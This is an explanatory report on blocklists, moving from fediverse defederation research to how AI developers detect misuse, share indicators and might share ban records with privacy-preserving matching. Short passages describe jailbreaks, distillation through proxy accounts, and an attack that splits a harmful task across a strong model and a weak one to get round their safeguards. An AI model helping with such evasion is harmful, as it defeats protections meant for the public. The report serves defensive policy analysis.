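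Defenders replied that Black people on the fediverse had faced years of abuse and needed a tool of their own, which many critics barely acknowledged. Some of The Bad Space's builders and supporters were themselves trans or queer. Black trans people objected to framing the dispute as one between Black people and trans people, since that left them out. Defenders also thought the fear of a universal default was far-fetched, because The Bad Space listed mastodon.social, which Mastodon's own organisation runs, and Mastodon was unlikely to recommend blocking its own server.

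Nobody has shown whether the list was biased against trans people overall, because that would require knowing what share of all instances trans people run, and no such census exists. Seirdy complained that critics guessed at the reasons for blocking individual servers when they should have been counting. The known facts fit a bug and one source's poor judgement better than a plan to silence trans people. But the critics were right about the danger, because instances would have cut thousands of connections without notice if they had been importing everything on the site automatically.

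The argument over Tech.LGBT continued after its mistaken listing on The Bad Space was fixed. Tech.LGBT's moderators later wrote that they had published an early post about the affair in a state of "unfettered panic", left out important details, and unwittingly lent credibility to a racist harassment campaign. In October, mastodon.art called on others to block Tech.LGBT in a #FediBlock campaign, repeating the earlier complaints against it and adding new ones.

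### Harassment and unpaid work

Ro received a great deal of racist abuse, and somebody flooded his website and The Bad Space with traffic to knock them offline. It is still unclear who did it. Ro stepped back from FSEP, and the Nivenly Foundation put the project on hold until he returned or somebody else took over. The foundation's founder, Kris Nóva, had also died days after the proposal came out. In November 2023, The Bad Space still had no obvious appeals process. It later added the form, interview and vote that Gehl describes.

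Harassment of this kind also affects the quality of a list. When compiling a list is dangerous, fewer people will do it or put their names to it, and operators have a reason to keep their sources secret. Secrecy protects the sources but makes the list harder to challenge.

The work is unpleasant even without harassment, because checking whether a server belongs on a list means looking at what its members post, which can include racism, threats and images of child abuse. Gehl notes that volunteers on the fediverse support each other through this and that IFTAS provides forums and other services for moderators. Proposals for better lists usually involve more work of the same kind. The Nexus of Privacy suggests independent reviews for bias by people from the groups most at risk, and asks who would pay for them.

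Many administrators have no time to check other people's lists. In *Will Admins Cope?* (2023), Anaobi, Raman and colleagues studied instances that run Pleroma, an alternative to Mastodon. Most had a single administrator and no other moderators, and administrators often took many months to act against other servers, even clearly controversial ones. A shared blocklist could greatly shorten that delay, but an overworked administrator could also import hundreds of judgements without reading any of them.

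### What changes when one server blocks another

The best evidence on the effects of defederation comes from Colglazier and colleagues, who studied 214 cases on Mastodon and Pleroma in 2021 and 2022. They looked at people who had been replying to somebody on the other server before the block and so lost a contact. Their final sample had 258 accounts on 71 blocked servers and 150 accounts on 52 blocking servers.

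People's posting habits change for many reasons, so the researchers paired each affected account with a similar one that had not gone through a defederation. They matched the accounts on how much they posted, how often they replied, how many other servers they talked to and how large their own server was. They then compared the change in each group over the 13 weeks before and after the block, a method called difference-in-differences. If both groups decline equally, the block probably had no effect. Any extra decline among the affected accounts is the estimate of the block's effect.

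| Accounts | Median change in posts | Median change among matched accounts |
|---|---|---|
| On blocked servers | −135.5 (−21.9%) | −18 (−9.5%) |
| On blocking servers | −54.5 (−10.7%) | −53.5 (−11.1%) |

People on the blocked servers posted noticeably less than their matched accounts, but people on the blocking servers did not, even though they had lost contacts too. A statistical model that allowed for existing trends gave the same result. It estimated that a typical account on a blocked server fell from 24.9 posts a week just before the block to 19.6 just after, compared with 22.8 for the matched account.

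The researchers also looked at whether blocking a server made users' posts more or less toxic. They used Perspective, a Google tool that estimates the probability that readers would find a post toxic, and found no detectable change on either side of the block. This isn't very surprising for the blocked server's members, since Mastodon did not tell them about the block or the reason for it.

This is fairly encouraging for administrators, because they can defederate a server without driving their own members away. But the study did not measure whether those members receive less abuse, which is what most administrators care about. It used Perspective to score what people wrote, not what they received, and its data covered only public posts. A block stops messages from the blocked server, but the study does not show whether the harassers then find another way in.

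The study also provides little evidence about shared blocklists. To keep the comparison clean, the researchers excluded every account that had gone through defederations on more than one day. Servers get onto a consensus blocklist because many instances have blocked them, usually at different times, so this rule would have excluded most of their members. The researchers also excluded blocks against servers with which nobody had yet interacted, and preventing that first contact is much of the point of importing a list. Being cut off by hundreds of instances could have a much larger effect than one block. Some of the lost activity may also have moved to accounts on other servers, which the study did not trace.

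### Whether blocks isolate the right servers

Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026) studied the network as a whole in *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*. They combined daily blocklists from August 2023 to July 2024 with a record of which instances' members followed each other. Of the 5,413 instances in their data, about 932 blocked others and about 4,848 had been blocked.

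The overall pattern hardly changed, although individual instances came and went. On an average day, 98.6% of pairs of instances had the same relationship as the day before. Part of that stability came from the method, because the researchers had only one snapshot of the follows and treated them as fixed. Stability also isn't evidence that the blocks were justified, since a network in which nobody revisited old mistakes would look stable too.

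The researchers then simulated how information would spread. Under the most favourable conditions, information that started among the blocking instances reached about 96% of them, and information that started among the blocked instances reached about 80% of them. Information passed less easily between the groups, especially from the blocked instances to the blocking ones. When they turned all the blocks into open connections, information travelled further but a gap remained, so some of the separation came from whom people chose to follow.

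Arregui-García and colleagues conclude that independent blocking decisions isolate "norm-violating domains" without central control. The simulation does suggest that uncoordinated blocks can limit a server's reach. The "norm-violating" label is less convincing, because about nine in ten instances in the data had been blocked by at least one other, which made being blocked close to normal. The researchers grouped those instances together without checking what their members had posted.

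### How many harmless people get cut off

*Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (Hassan, Raman and colleagues, 2021) examined posts, using data collected from 1,298 Pleroma instances between December 2020 and April 2021. Only 15.5% of the instances had been rejected, Pleroma's term for defederated, but they had 86.2% of the users. Most rejected instances were rejected by fewer than ten others, so their members had lost contact with only a small part of the network.

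The blocks do not look arbitrary. The researchers read through 92 rejected instances, and about 91% of those they could label featured hateful, sexually explicit or profane material. They also used Perspective to score public posts by about 1,620 people on rejected instances with more than one user. Each post received scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity, profanity and sexual content, and the researchers counted a person as harmful if the average of that person's posts reached 0.8 on any of the three. Only 4.2% of the people met that threshold, and the paper calls the other 95.8% collateral damage.

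It is easy to read too much into that figure, because very few people are abusive in nearly every post. Suppose somebody posts one threat, which scores 0.95, for every nine harmless remarks that score 0.05. The study would count them as harmless because their average is 0.14. Kiwifarms.cc had an average toxicity score of just 0.24, although the paper describes it as well known for trolling and it had the second-highest number of rejections among Pleroma instances. The tool also ignored images and couldn't detect when a polite message was part of a harassment campaign.

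Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 reduces the harmless share only to 86.4%, but a user would still have to be abusive in about half their posts to reach that cut-off. The true share of harmless users is therefore probably lower than either figure. Unless it is much lower, blocking a whole server still affects many people who did nothing to deserve it.

Hassan and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage. Administrators could remove only images from a server where images are the problem, or attach a warning to its posts. They could also act against individual users, with software that automatically restricts anyone who has received a certain number of complaints. This would spare the other users on that person's server, but administrators would have to keep records about people on other servers.

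## What do AI developers already share about misuse?

AI developers keep records about individual users because they could not enforce bans without them. They also tell each other about some of the misuse they find. As far as public sources show, they mostly share technical signs of misuse and descriptions of groups, and don't tell rivals which customers they have banned.

### How a developer catches a user

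Developers handle too many conversations for staff to read, so software checks them first. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags conversations that appear to involve a prohibited use. For uploaded images, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) also describes hash matching, which compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images.

Staff then review some of what the software flags. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described one case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After the automated system flagged an account, human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and, separately, whether to tell the police. Such judgements are hard because people write about violence for many reasons; OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions fiction, history, politics and fear of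 something in the news.

Some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Investigators therefore look for what accounts have in common, such as payment methods, network addresses and hours of activity.

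Developers also draw on what users write. In February 2026, OpenAI described a small set of accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, mostly worked during mainland Chinese business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Many innocent people fit that description, but these users had also asked about American officials and federal buildings, and had drafted emails that looked like attempts to trick the recipients.

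OpenAI can ban a set of accounts, which it calls a cluster, without finding out exactly who is behind it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports bans on two clusters that had generated posts about American data centres and tariffs. Its investigators thought the first probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, but they couldn't establish which institution the second belonged to. The name field in a ban record for accounts like these might be nearly empty.

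The user may get a warning, a suspension or a permanent ban. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and its grounds for enforcement include using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. In October 2026 it also began to target people who repeatedly abuse Claude, according to *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026). An entry that said only "banned by Anthropic" could therefore refer to someone trying to make a bomb or someone who repeatedly insulted Claude.

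### What the companies tell each other

Developers publish some of their findings as threat reports, which describe how a group worked and usually leave out users' names. Rivals can read these reports, and so can the people described in them. Some findings also reach other developers more directly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum helped to notify researchers at other member companies about OpenAI's threat reports and about several jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, that Anthropic had published.

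AI developers share other information privately. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned a network of accounts in Cambodia, then sent indicators to industry partners and the authorities. An indicator is a technical sign of misuse, such as a network address or a pattern of requests, and need not include anyone's name. OpenAI also shared indicators after disabling accounts used by Russian-speaking malware developers. In both cases, OpenAI refers only to "industry partners", which may or may not include rival AI developers.

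### Sharing evidence about copied models

The clearest example of information sharing between rivals concerns adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model against that company's terms. Developers also commonly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of adversarial distillation, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

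Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through many accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, industry partners confirmed they had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic says it is sharing indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Six weeks after Anthropic's post, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun exchanging information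 through the Forum to detect distillation.

A list of banned accounts would have helped little here, because the proxy services replaced accounts easily. The pattern of requests was harder to disguise because it depended on what the companies were trying to copy.

Distillation is also an unusually easy subject for rivals to cooperate on, because the developers are the victims and all of them could lose business to a cheap copy. They have less incentive to cooperate against a romance scammer, who is a paying customer and harms strangers.

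### What the Forum's agreement covers

The Forum already had an agreement under which members could share information. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed it in March 2025. It is voluntary and, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), covers three subjects:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
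- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to develop a biological weapon

The Forum's examples of threat information include "potential threat actors", so members can perhaps name a hostile organisation to each other. Most banned customers fit the Forum's categories less well. For example, someone who pays for ChatGPT and uses it to translate love letters to fraud victims has not broken into anything, and asking it about guns before a shooting does not reveal a dangerous new capability.

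The agreement also limits members to nine uses of the information, including improving threat detection, profiling threat actors and testing models. Refusing a customer is not on the list, but a company could probably use an indicator to spot a suspicious account and then ban the account based on evidence the company gathered itself.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. It gives no figures. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, who directs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that these channels should prioritize useful signals over volume and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law.

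The known exchanges contain different kinds of information:

| Exchange | What passes | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Public threat reports | How a group operated | Finding about a group |
| WhatsApp to OpenAI | A lead on a scam network | Probably a finding about a group |
| OpenAI to industry partners | Signs of scams and malware development | Indicators |
| Anthropic to other AI developers | Signs of distillation | Indicators |
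| Industry partners to Anthropic | Sightings of the same distillers | Finding about a group |
| Forum members to each other | Jailbreaks and other weaknesses | Mostly about models, sometimes indicators |
| One AI developer to another | Names of banned customers | Ban record (no known public example) |

These categories can overlap. If OpenAI gave a rival the email address behind a scam account as an indicator, the rival could turn away the account's owner without seeing a list of banned users.

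### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is a test case for sharing banned-user records, because OpenAI had banned the attacker eight months earlier. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at a school, and then herself.

In her letter, O'Leary says that reviewers in June 2025 did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required before it would contact the police. The company has since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account to the police today. It also had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it discovered this user's second account only after her name became public.

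Victims and their families dispute parts of this. They allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team overruled them, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, was involved. The plaintiffs' lawyers also allege that OpenAI told banned users they could immediately open a new account with a different email address, the Daily Tribune (2026) reported.

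In April, Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the public still did not know what was in the second account or when she had used it. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce information about its practices and her interactions with its software. Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026) says the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order.

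On the known facts, telling other developers about the ban would probably have changed nothing. She returned to OpenAI, which already had a record of her but failed to connect her to it. Neither OpenAI's account nor the reported allegations contain any claim that she used a rival's service.

If she had gone to a rival company, a shared record might have led it to refuse her or watch her more closely. Its staff might even have called the police when OpenAI's did not, but they would have needed to know what she had written, not just that she had been banned. A police referral in June 2025, or better detection of returning users at OpenAI, had a more direct chance of making a difference.

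OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026). OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, so it's unclear how much its practice has changed.

### When misuse is split between models

Sharing is more useful when one operation uses several companies' models, because each company sees only part of the activity. In October 2025, OpenAI described an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier disruption. It used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models, and only those companies could see the resulting videos.

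Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this kind of division in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. An attacker breaks a harmful task into parts, giving the difficult but innocent-looking ones to a powerful model with good safeguards and the openly malicious ones to a weaker model that refuses less. In their tests, combinations of models produced hacking scripts, insecure code and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

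Ban records wouldn't do much against this attack. The powerful model's developer sees only innocent requests, so it has no reason to ban anyone, and the weaker model may be running on the attacker's own computer. If both models are online services, though, the companies might discover by comparing indicators that the same network address is behind both halves of the task, even before either had grounds for a ban.

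Bans may also push people from one service to another. IT Brew (2025) quotes Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of Resemble.ai, who said OpenAI's October report showed bad actors "hopping between models when they get banned". His company sells deepfake detection, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. Using several models also does not prove that a ban caused the move.

### Whether to share bans at all

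Ban records would help most against persistent offenders who can't easily change their identity. Suppose a scammer works her way through four developers and each takes six weeks to catch her, which gives her 24 weeks in all. If a shared record lets each of the last three recognise her half the time and refuse her immediately, she can expect

6 + 3 × 0.5 × 6 = 15 weeks.

If she disguises herself well enough that they recognise her only one time in ten, she gets about 22 weeks. The numbers are invented, but the difference could matter a great deal to her victims. OpenAI thought the Cambodian romance scam it reported in February was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

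The same record would also spread mistakes. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI suspended a large number of accounts, which a reply in the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* calls a "mass suspension event". According to the reply, OpenAI's status updates later reported the problem as resolved, but anyone still suspended would need an individual review. If OpenAI had shared those suspensions with its rivals, users could have lost access to those companies' services too, and every company would have had to reverse the error. People who struggle to get an explanation from one company have good reason to fear a record shared by all of them.

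Some correct bans would also be unfair to share. The scam network that OpenAI reported in July showed signs that criminals had trafficked some of the workers and forced them to take part, but OpenAI could not tell which ones. Closing their accounts may have been the only way to stop the fraud, but a shared ban record could still count against a worker who had escaped.

Others might try to get their enemies listed. The Chinese user whom OpenAI banned for planning influence operations described filing false reports to get dissidents' social media accounts taken down, sometimes with AI-generated screenshots as evidence. A register that relied only on developers' own logs would be harder to fool with false reports, although an attacker could still get someone listed by stealing their account and misusing it.

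A shared record might also make people less candid. Someone with violent thoughts may keep quiet or switch to a model on their own computer if they believe one alarming conversation could lock them out of every major chatbot. Nobody would then be able to notice if the thoughts became a plan.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, would rather see governments require companies to report violent threats. He told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who make money from them. One advantage of his proposal over a register shared by developers is that the police can investigate a person, while another developer can only refuse an account.

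A register limited to planned violence would therefore add little to a good system of police referrals, although it might be short enough for staff to check every entry. Rival developers would learn more from a register that included fraud, but it would be far longer, and many of its entries might contain only an email address that the scammer had already abandoned.

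## What would a shared ban record contain, and how would it be matched?

A useful shared ban record needs identifiers that the banned user is likely to use again and enough detail for another developer to decide how to respond. FIRES, the fediverse protocol for sharing moderation advice, is a reasonable starting point because its entries include reasons and operators can withdraw the entries.

| Field | FIRES entry about a server | Ban record about a person or firm |
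|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Domain name | Several, such as an email address, phone number, payment card, identity document or company number |
| Reason | Labels from a shared vocabulary | The same, with labels for AI misuse |
| Severity | Accept, filter, reject or drop | Note, review or refuse |
| Evidence | A comment | A short summary and a case number |
| Date | Order of entry | Dates of the misuse, the ban and the entry |
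| Expiry | None that FediBlockHole reads | One for the record and one for each identifier |
| Retraction | Withdraws the operator's own entry | The same, but compulsory for subscribers |

The reason field needs little change. According to FediBlockHole's draft documentation, each FIRES label has its own web address and can have names in several languages, so developers in different countries could read the same entry. Developers would need new labels, though, because the existing ones are for social media, where offences such as adversarial distillation don't arise. The labels would also have to separate fraud from offences that matter only to one company, such as using Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

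To express severity, a shared record needs to use actions that a developer can take against a customer. FediBlockHole lets an administrator limit how severely the program acts on a particular source's advice. A developer could similarly let a rival's entry trigger a review of an account but never an automatic refusal. Developers might also disagree about the same person. Emelia Smith, who developed FIRES, suggested in a review of sgrigson's code for FediBlockHole that software could resolve such conflicts by applying the harsher advice, applying the milder advice, or asking a human. Asking a human is slow, but probably worth it when somebody could lose access to several services.

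Retractions need a stricter rule than they have on the fediverse. In FediBlockHole's draft, a retraction doesn't remove a block from the administrator's server unless the administrator has enabled this for the source. Smith argued that the option should probably be on by default, with the administrator involved in each removal. A developer that has wrongly banned someone can't rely on its rivals to have chosen the right setting. FIRES operators can also downgrade a recommendation to an advisory, which ends the block but leaves the concern on file. That would suit a user whose offence turned out to be minor but would be unfair to an innocent one.

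Evidence is the hardest field to fill, because sharing it would usually expose a customer's private conversations. As a compromise, the record could summarize the kind of misuse, how often it happened, whether a human reviewed it, and whether someone might have stolen the account. A case number would let the second developer ask the first for more detail, at least for a while. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers have arrangements that exclude their content or retain no data. Unless a developer saves the evidence when it bans someone, it may be impossible to check the entry if the user disputes it a year later.

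A ban record should also expire. *Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2011) describes a system for blocking anonymous visitors to websites. Its bans lapse because it seemed right to forgive misbehaviour after a time, and because a banned internet address might soon belong to someone else. Phone companies reassign numbers too, so each identifier should have its own expiry date. A phone number might stay on a record for a year, and a passport number for as long as the ban lasts.

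### Why people are harder to identify than servers

A domain name points to one server, but a person may have several email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards and devices, and may share some of them with other people. If a couple pays for two accounts with one card, a ban record that lists the card can flag the wrong spouse. Identifiers that are harder to replace than an email address make bans harder to evade, but they also tend to be more sensitive, so a record containing them would do more damage if it leaked.

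Companies are easier to identify than individuals. A registration number is usually public and belongs to one company, so an entry for a corporate API customer could work much like an entry for a server. The owner can register another company, but that takes more effort than opening an email account.

An entry about a firm can affect people who did nothing wrong. In oli's thread, Smith considered adding priorities to FIRES so that an operator could recommend blocking a server except for certain accounts. Developers could similarly list a fraudulent firm but exempt employees who had no part in the fraud.

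### How developers check identities

A developer learns most of what it knows about its customers from their accounts and payments. *Beyond Training* describes a standard under which a platform verifies each API customer's identity and can trace requests to that customer. It distinguishes this standard from full "know your customer" checks, the kind regulators require of banks.

Developers ask some users for identity documents. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that people may need to show a physical government ID, and sometimes take a selfie, to use certain models and features. Businesses may have to provide their legal name, address and an official number. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to blocked access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that when OpenAI introduced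 the check in April 2025, the limit was one organisation per ID every 90 days.

This gives OpenAI a way to notice when the same person turns up twice, but only if that person wants something that requires verification. Anyone who isn't approved can continue with their existing access. OpenAI also occasionally asks for ID to confirm that someone is eligible to use its services at all, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

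Anthropic also checks identity selectively. *Identity verification on Claude* gives a few purposes for the checks, including access to certain capabilities and routine "platform integrity checks". An individual needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said in June 2026 that a new policy on ID checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. The spokesperson said the policy was meant to let them appeal.

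Developers hold the strongest identifiers mainly for people who were willing to provide them, so a register based on identity documents would be best at recognising people who had cooperated. A scammer who expects to lose her account anyway has little reason to show her passport, and can abandon the account when asked for it.

An outside company, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic has promised that verification data stays between the user, Anthropic and its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires otherwise. It would presumably have to change that promise before putting passport numbers in a ban record shared with rival developers.

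OpenAI uses Persona too, for age checks in Italy, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* A vendor that works for several developers could, in principle, notice when the same passport is used at two of them. Neither company says that Persona does this.

### Why hashing hides so little

Developers might try to avoid exposing phone numbers by hashing them. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string. The same text always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards. Two developers could therefore hash their users' phone numbers and look for strings that appear on both lists.

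But an attacker doesn't need to run the function backwards. Ten-digit phone numbers allow only

10¹⁰ = 10 billion

values. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second can hash all of them in ten seconds, then look up every string on the list. There are far more possible email addresses, but the attacker can start with a large collection of real ones.

A deliberately slow hash function helps somewhat. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, hashing every phone number would take one machine about 32 years, but a thousand machines could do it in about 12 days. A blackmailer might think a ban record is worth that effort.

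Developers could also mix a secret key into the hash so that outsiders can't test guesses. But if every developer has the key so it can compare hashes, an employee at any of them can still test every phone number. A separate organisation could keep the key and limit how many numbers each developer may submit. That is safer, but the organisation would see the numbers unless the developers disguised them first.

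Matching by hash also fails when the same identifier is written in different ways. A phone number with and without its country code produces two unrelated hashes, so developers would first have to agree on a standard format for each type of identifier. Hashed data may still count as personal data under the law.

### Private set intersection, step by step

Private set intersection lets two developers find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. One well-known protocol uses the mathematics behind Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a way for two computers to agree on a secret over a public connection. A computer can easily raise a number to a power and keep the remainder after a division, but if the numbers are hundreds of digits long, there is no publicly known practical way for an ordinary computer to work out which power was used.

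Suppose developer A has banned two people and developer B wants to check two new customers. This example uses remainders after division by 23, which keeps the arithmetic short but offers no security.

1. Both developers turn phone numbers into ordinary numbers by the same public method. A's banned users become 4 and 12, and B's customers become 4 and 13. One person is on both lists, but neither developer knows that yet.
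2. A secretly chooses the power 3, and B secretly chooses 7.
3. A raises its numbers to the power of 3 and sends B the remainders. Since 4³ = 64 leaves 18 and 12³ = 1,728 leaves 3, B receives 18 and 3, in random order.
4. B raises its own numbers to the power of 7 and sends A the remainders, which are 8 and 9.
5. A raises those to the power of 3 and returns the results, 6 and 16, in the same order.
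6. B raises A's 18 and 3 to the power of 7, which gives 6 and 2.

B now has 6 and 16 for its own customers, and 6 and 2 for A's banned users. The 6 appears in both pairs, so B's first customer is on A's list. The method works because the order of the powers doesn't matter:

(4³)⁷ = (4⁷)³ = 4²¹.

With numbers of a realistic size, B can't tell who A's other banned user is. B also can't test guesses on its own machines, as it could with hashes, because it doesn't know A's secret power. It could add guesses to its own list, but A sees how long that list is and can refuse to process ten billion entries. In this version, A doesn't find out which customer matched, or whether any did. But if B then asks for the case file, A learns who B's new customer is.

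The protocol cannot check whether A's list is honest or accurate. If A has banned the wrong person, or added someone just because it dislikes them, B still gets a valid match.

### Proving that you aren't on the list

In anonymous blocklisting, users prove that they aren't on a blocklist without revealing who they are. Nymble, the earlier system whose bans lapse, splits the work between two organisations so that neither knows both who a visitor is and which website she uses.

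The visitor first shows a "pseudonym manager" that she controls something hard to collect in large numbers. Tsang and colleagues used internet addresses, but suggested that email addresses or identity certificates could also work. The pseudonym manager uses a secret key to turn her address into a pseudonym. She takes the pseudonym to a "nymble manager", which gives her tickets for one website. The website can't tell that two tickets belong to the same person.

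If she misbehaves, the website sends the offending ticket to the nymble manager and receives a piece of data called a seed, which lets it recognise her later tickets. The ban lasts until the end of a set period, such as a day, and her visits before the complaint stay anonymous. She can also download the website's blocklist and check whether she is on it before she connects.

Tsang and colleagues argue that Nymble lets a website block people for any reason, because blocked users keep their privacy. That argument works for someone who wants to edit an encyclopedia page, but a programmer whose business depends on a model has much more than privacy at stake when a developer blocks her, so the reason still matters. A Nymble ticket also works for only one website, so a ban there doesn't apply anywhere else.

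*SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) describes a system in which websites can assemble their blocklists from other websites' lists. A user proves that no entry on the blocklist is hers with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else. Checking the proof is quick even when the list is long, because the work grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

However, removing one entry from a SNARKBlock list forces all the remaining users to generate new proofs, according to *ShadowBlock* (2025), which proposes an alternative. AI developers would need to correct mistakes often, and each correction would burden their innocent customers with this work.

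The design closest to the fediverse comes from Soler, Dafonte and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Anonymous Blocklisting across Service Providers and its Application to Group Messaging*, who cite the fediverse as an example of communities that set their own blocking policies. Each community keeps its own blocklist and chooses which other communities' lists to enforce. Soler and colleagues built it for messaging groups, but the same steps could work for AI developers:

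1. An identity provider gives each user one signed credential, tied to a secret number x.
2. Each developer publishes a random value s. The user's pseudonym with that developer is PRF_x(s), where PRF is a function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know x. She has a different pseudonym with every developer, and nobody else can link them.
3. If developer A bans her, it adds her pseudonym with A to its blocklist.
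4. When she tries to join developer B, which enforces A's list, she has to prove that her credential is valid and that neither her pseudonym with A nor her pseudonym with B is on a blocklist. She can't, so B turns her away without learning her pseudonym with A.

Unlike in some earlier systems, users don't have to process every new entry, but they need a separate proof for each blocklist that B enforces. A can also unblock a pseudonym.

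The scheme assumes that the identity provider never gives one person two credentials under different identities. Otherwise, a banned user can get a second credential and prove that it isn't on any list. AI developers find this requirement the hardest to meet, and if they had a provider that met it, they could catch many returning users with a much simpler system.

Anonymous blocklisting also leaves B's staff with little to review, since they learn only that someone failed to produce a proof. *zk-promises* describes a system that can ban an anonymous user, or just lower her reputation, long after the offence. Being able to act late would suit AI misuse, which investigators may take weeks to notice.

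### How many matches would be right

Any method of matching records will flag some innocent people. Suppose a developer checks 100 million innocent accounts, one in 10,000 of which produces a false match because of a recycled phone number or a shared card, and the check also catches 3,000 of 5,000 returning banned users. It would then flag 10,000 innocent accounts along with those 3,000 users. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible enough to illustrate the problem.

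The check flags 100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 innocent accounts, along with the 3,000 returning users. The share of flags that are right is

3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 10,000) ≈ 23%.

The check correctly clears 99.99% of innocent accounts, but more than three quarters of its flags are wrong because innocent accounts outnumber returning banned users by 20,000 to one. If one in ten of the original bans was a mistake, only 2,700 of the 13,000 flags, or about 21%, would identify someone who had misused a model.

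Requiring two identifiers to match would greatly reduce false matches. Suppose the false-match rate falls to one in a million, so that only 100 innocent accounts match. If a returning user has a 60% chance of reusing each identifier, and the two chances are independent, the check catches 36% of the 5,000 returning users, or 1,800 people. About 95% of the flags are then right, but the check misses 1,200 returning users whom a check on one identifier would have caught. Family members may share a card and a phone number, so the second identifier might prevent fewer false matches than these figures suggest.

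One person could review all 13,000 flags, but at ten minutes each this would take about 2,200 hours, or a bit more than a year of working time. The reviewer would often have little evidence to judge, since a new account may not contain any conversations yet. Watching the account more closely for a few weeks would probably be fairer than refusing it, and would give the developer its own evidence.

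False matches would also tend to repeat. Someone who is assigned a scammer's old phone number would match the same entry at every developer that checks it, and the developers' refusals might look like independent evidence against her, as copied votes do on a fediverse blocklist. Private set intersection would protect her privacy but would not make the match more accurate.

### Sharing signs of misuse instead

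Developers can avoid much of this by sharing indicators, as some already do. If A describes a scam group's unusual pattern of requests, B can search its traffic for the pattern and ban accounts based on its own evidence. B may also find scammers A has never banned.

Indicators work only once the misuse has started, whereas a ban record might stop a returning user on her first day. Indicators can also flag innocent people. Thousands of customers may share a VPN's network address with one scammer, so a matching address is a good reason to review an account but not to close it.

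A developer could go further and share a detector, a model trained to recognise a kind of misuse. The training conversations would stay with the developer that collected them. In 2025, researchers explored a similar arrangement in which Mastodon instances would exchange partly trained moderation models. They used 219,577 posts by 44,840 people on 50 instances. Because they didn't have the administrators' decisions, they used Google's Perspective to label which posts were toxic, and so applied one definition of toxicity to every instance.

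Fediverse administrators disagree about what to remove, and AI developers also have different rules. A detector trained on one company's bans would learn that company's rules and its mistakes. Another company could reduce this problem by testing the detector on conversations its own staff had already judged. It couldn't check a ban record this way if it had no conversations with the banned user.

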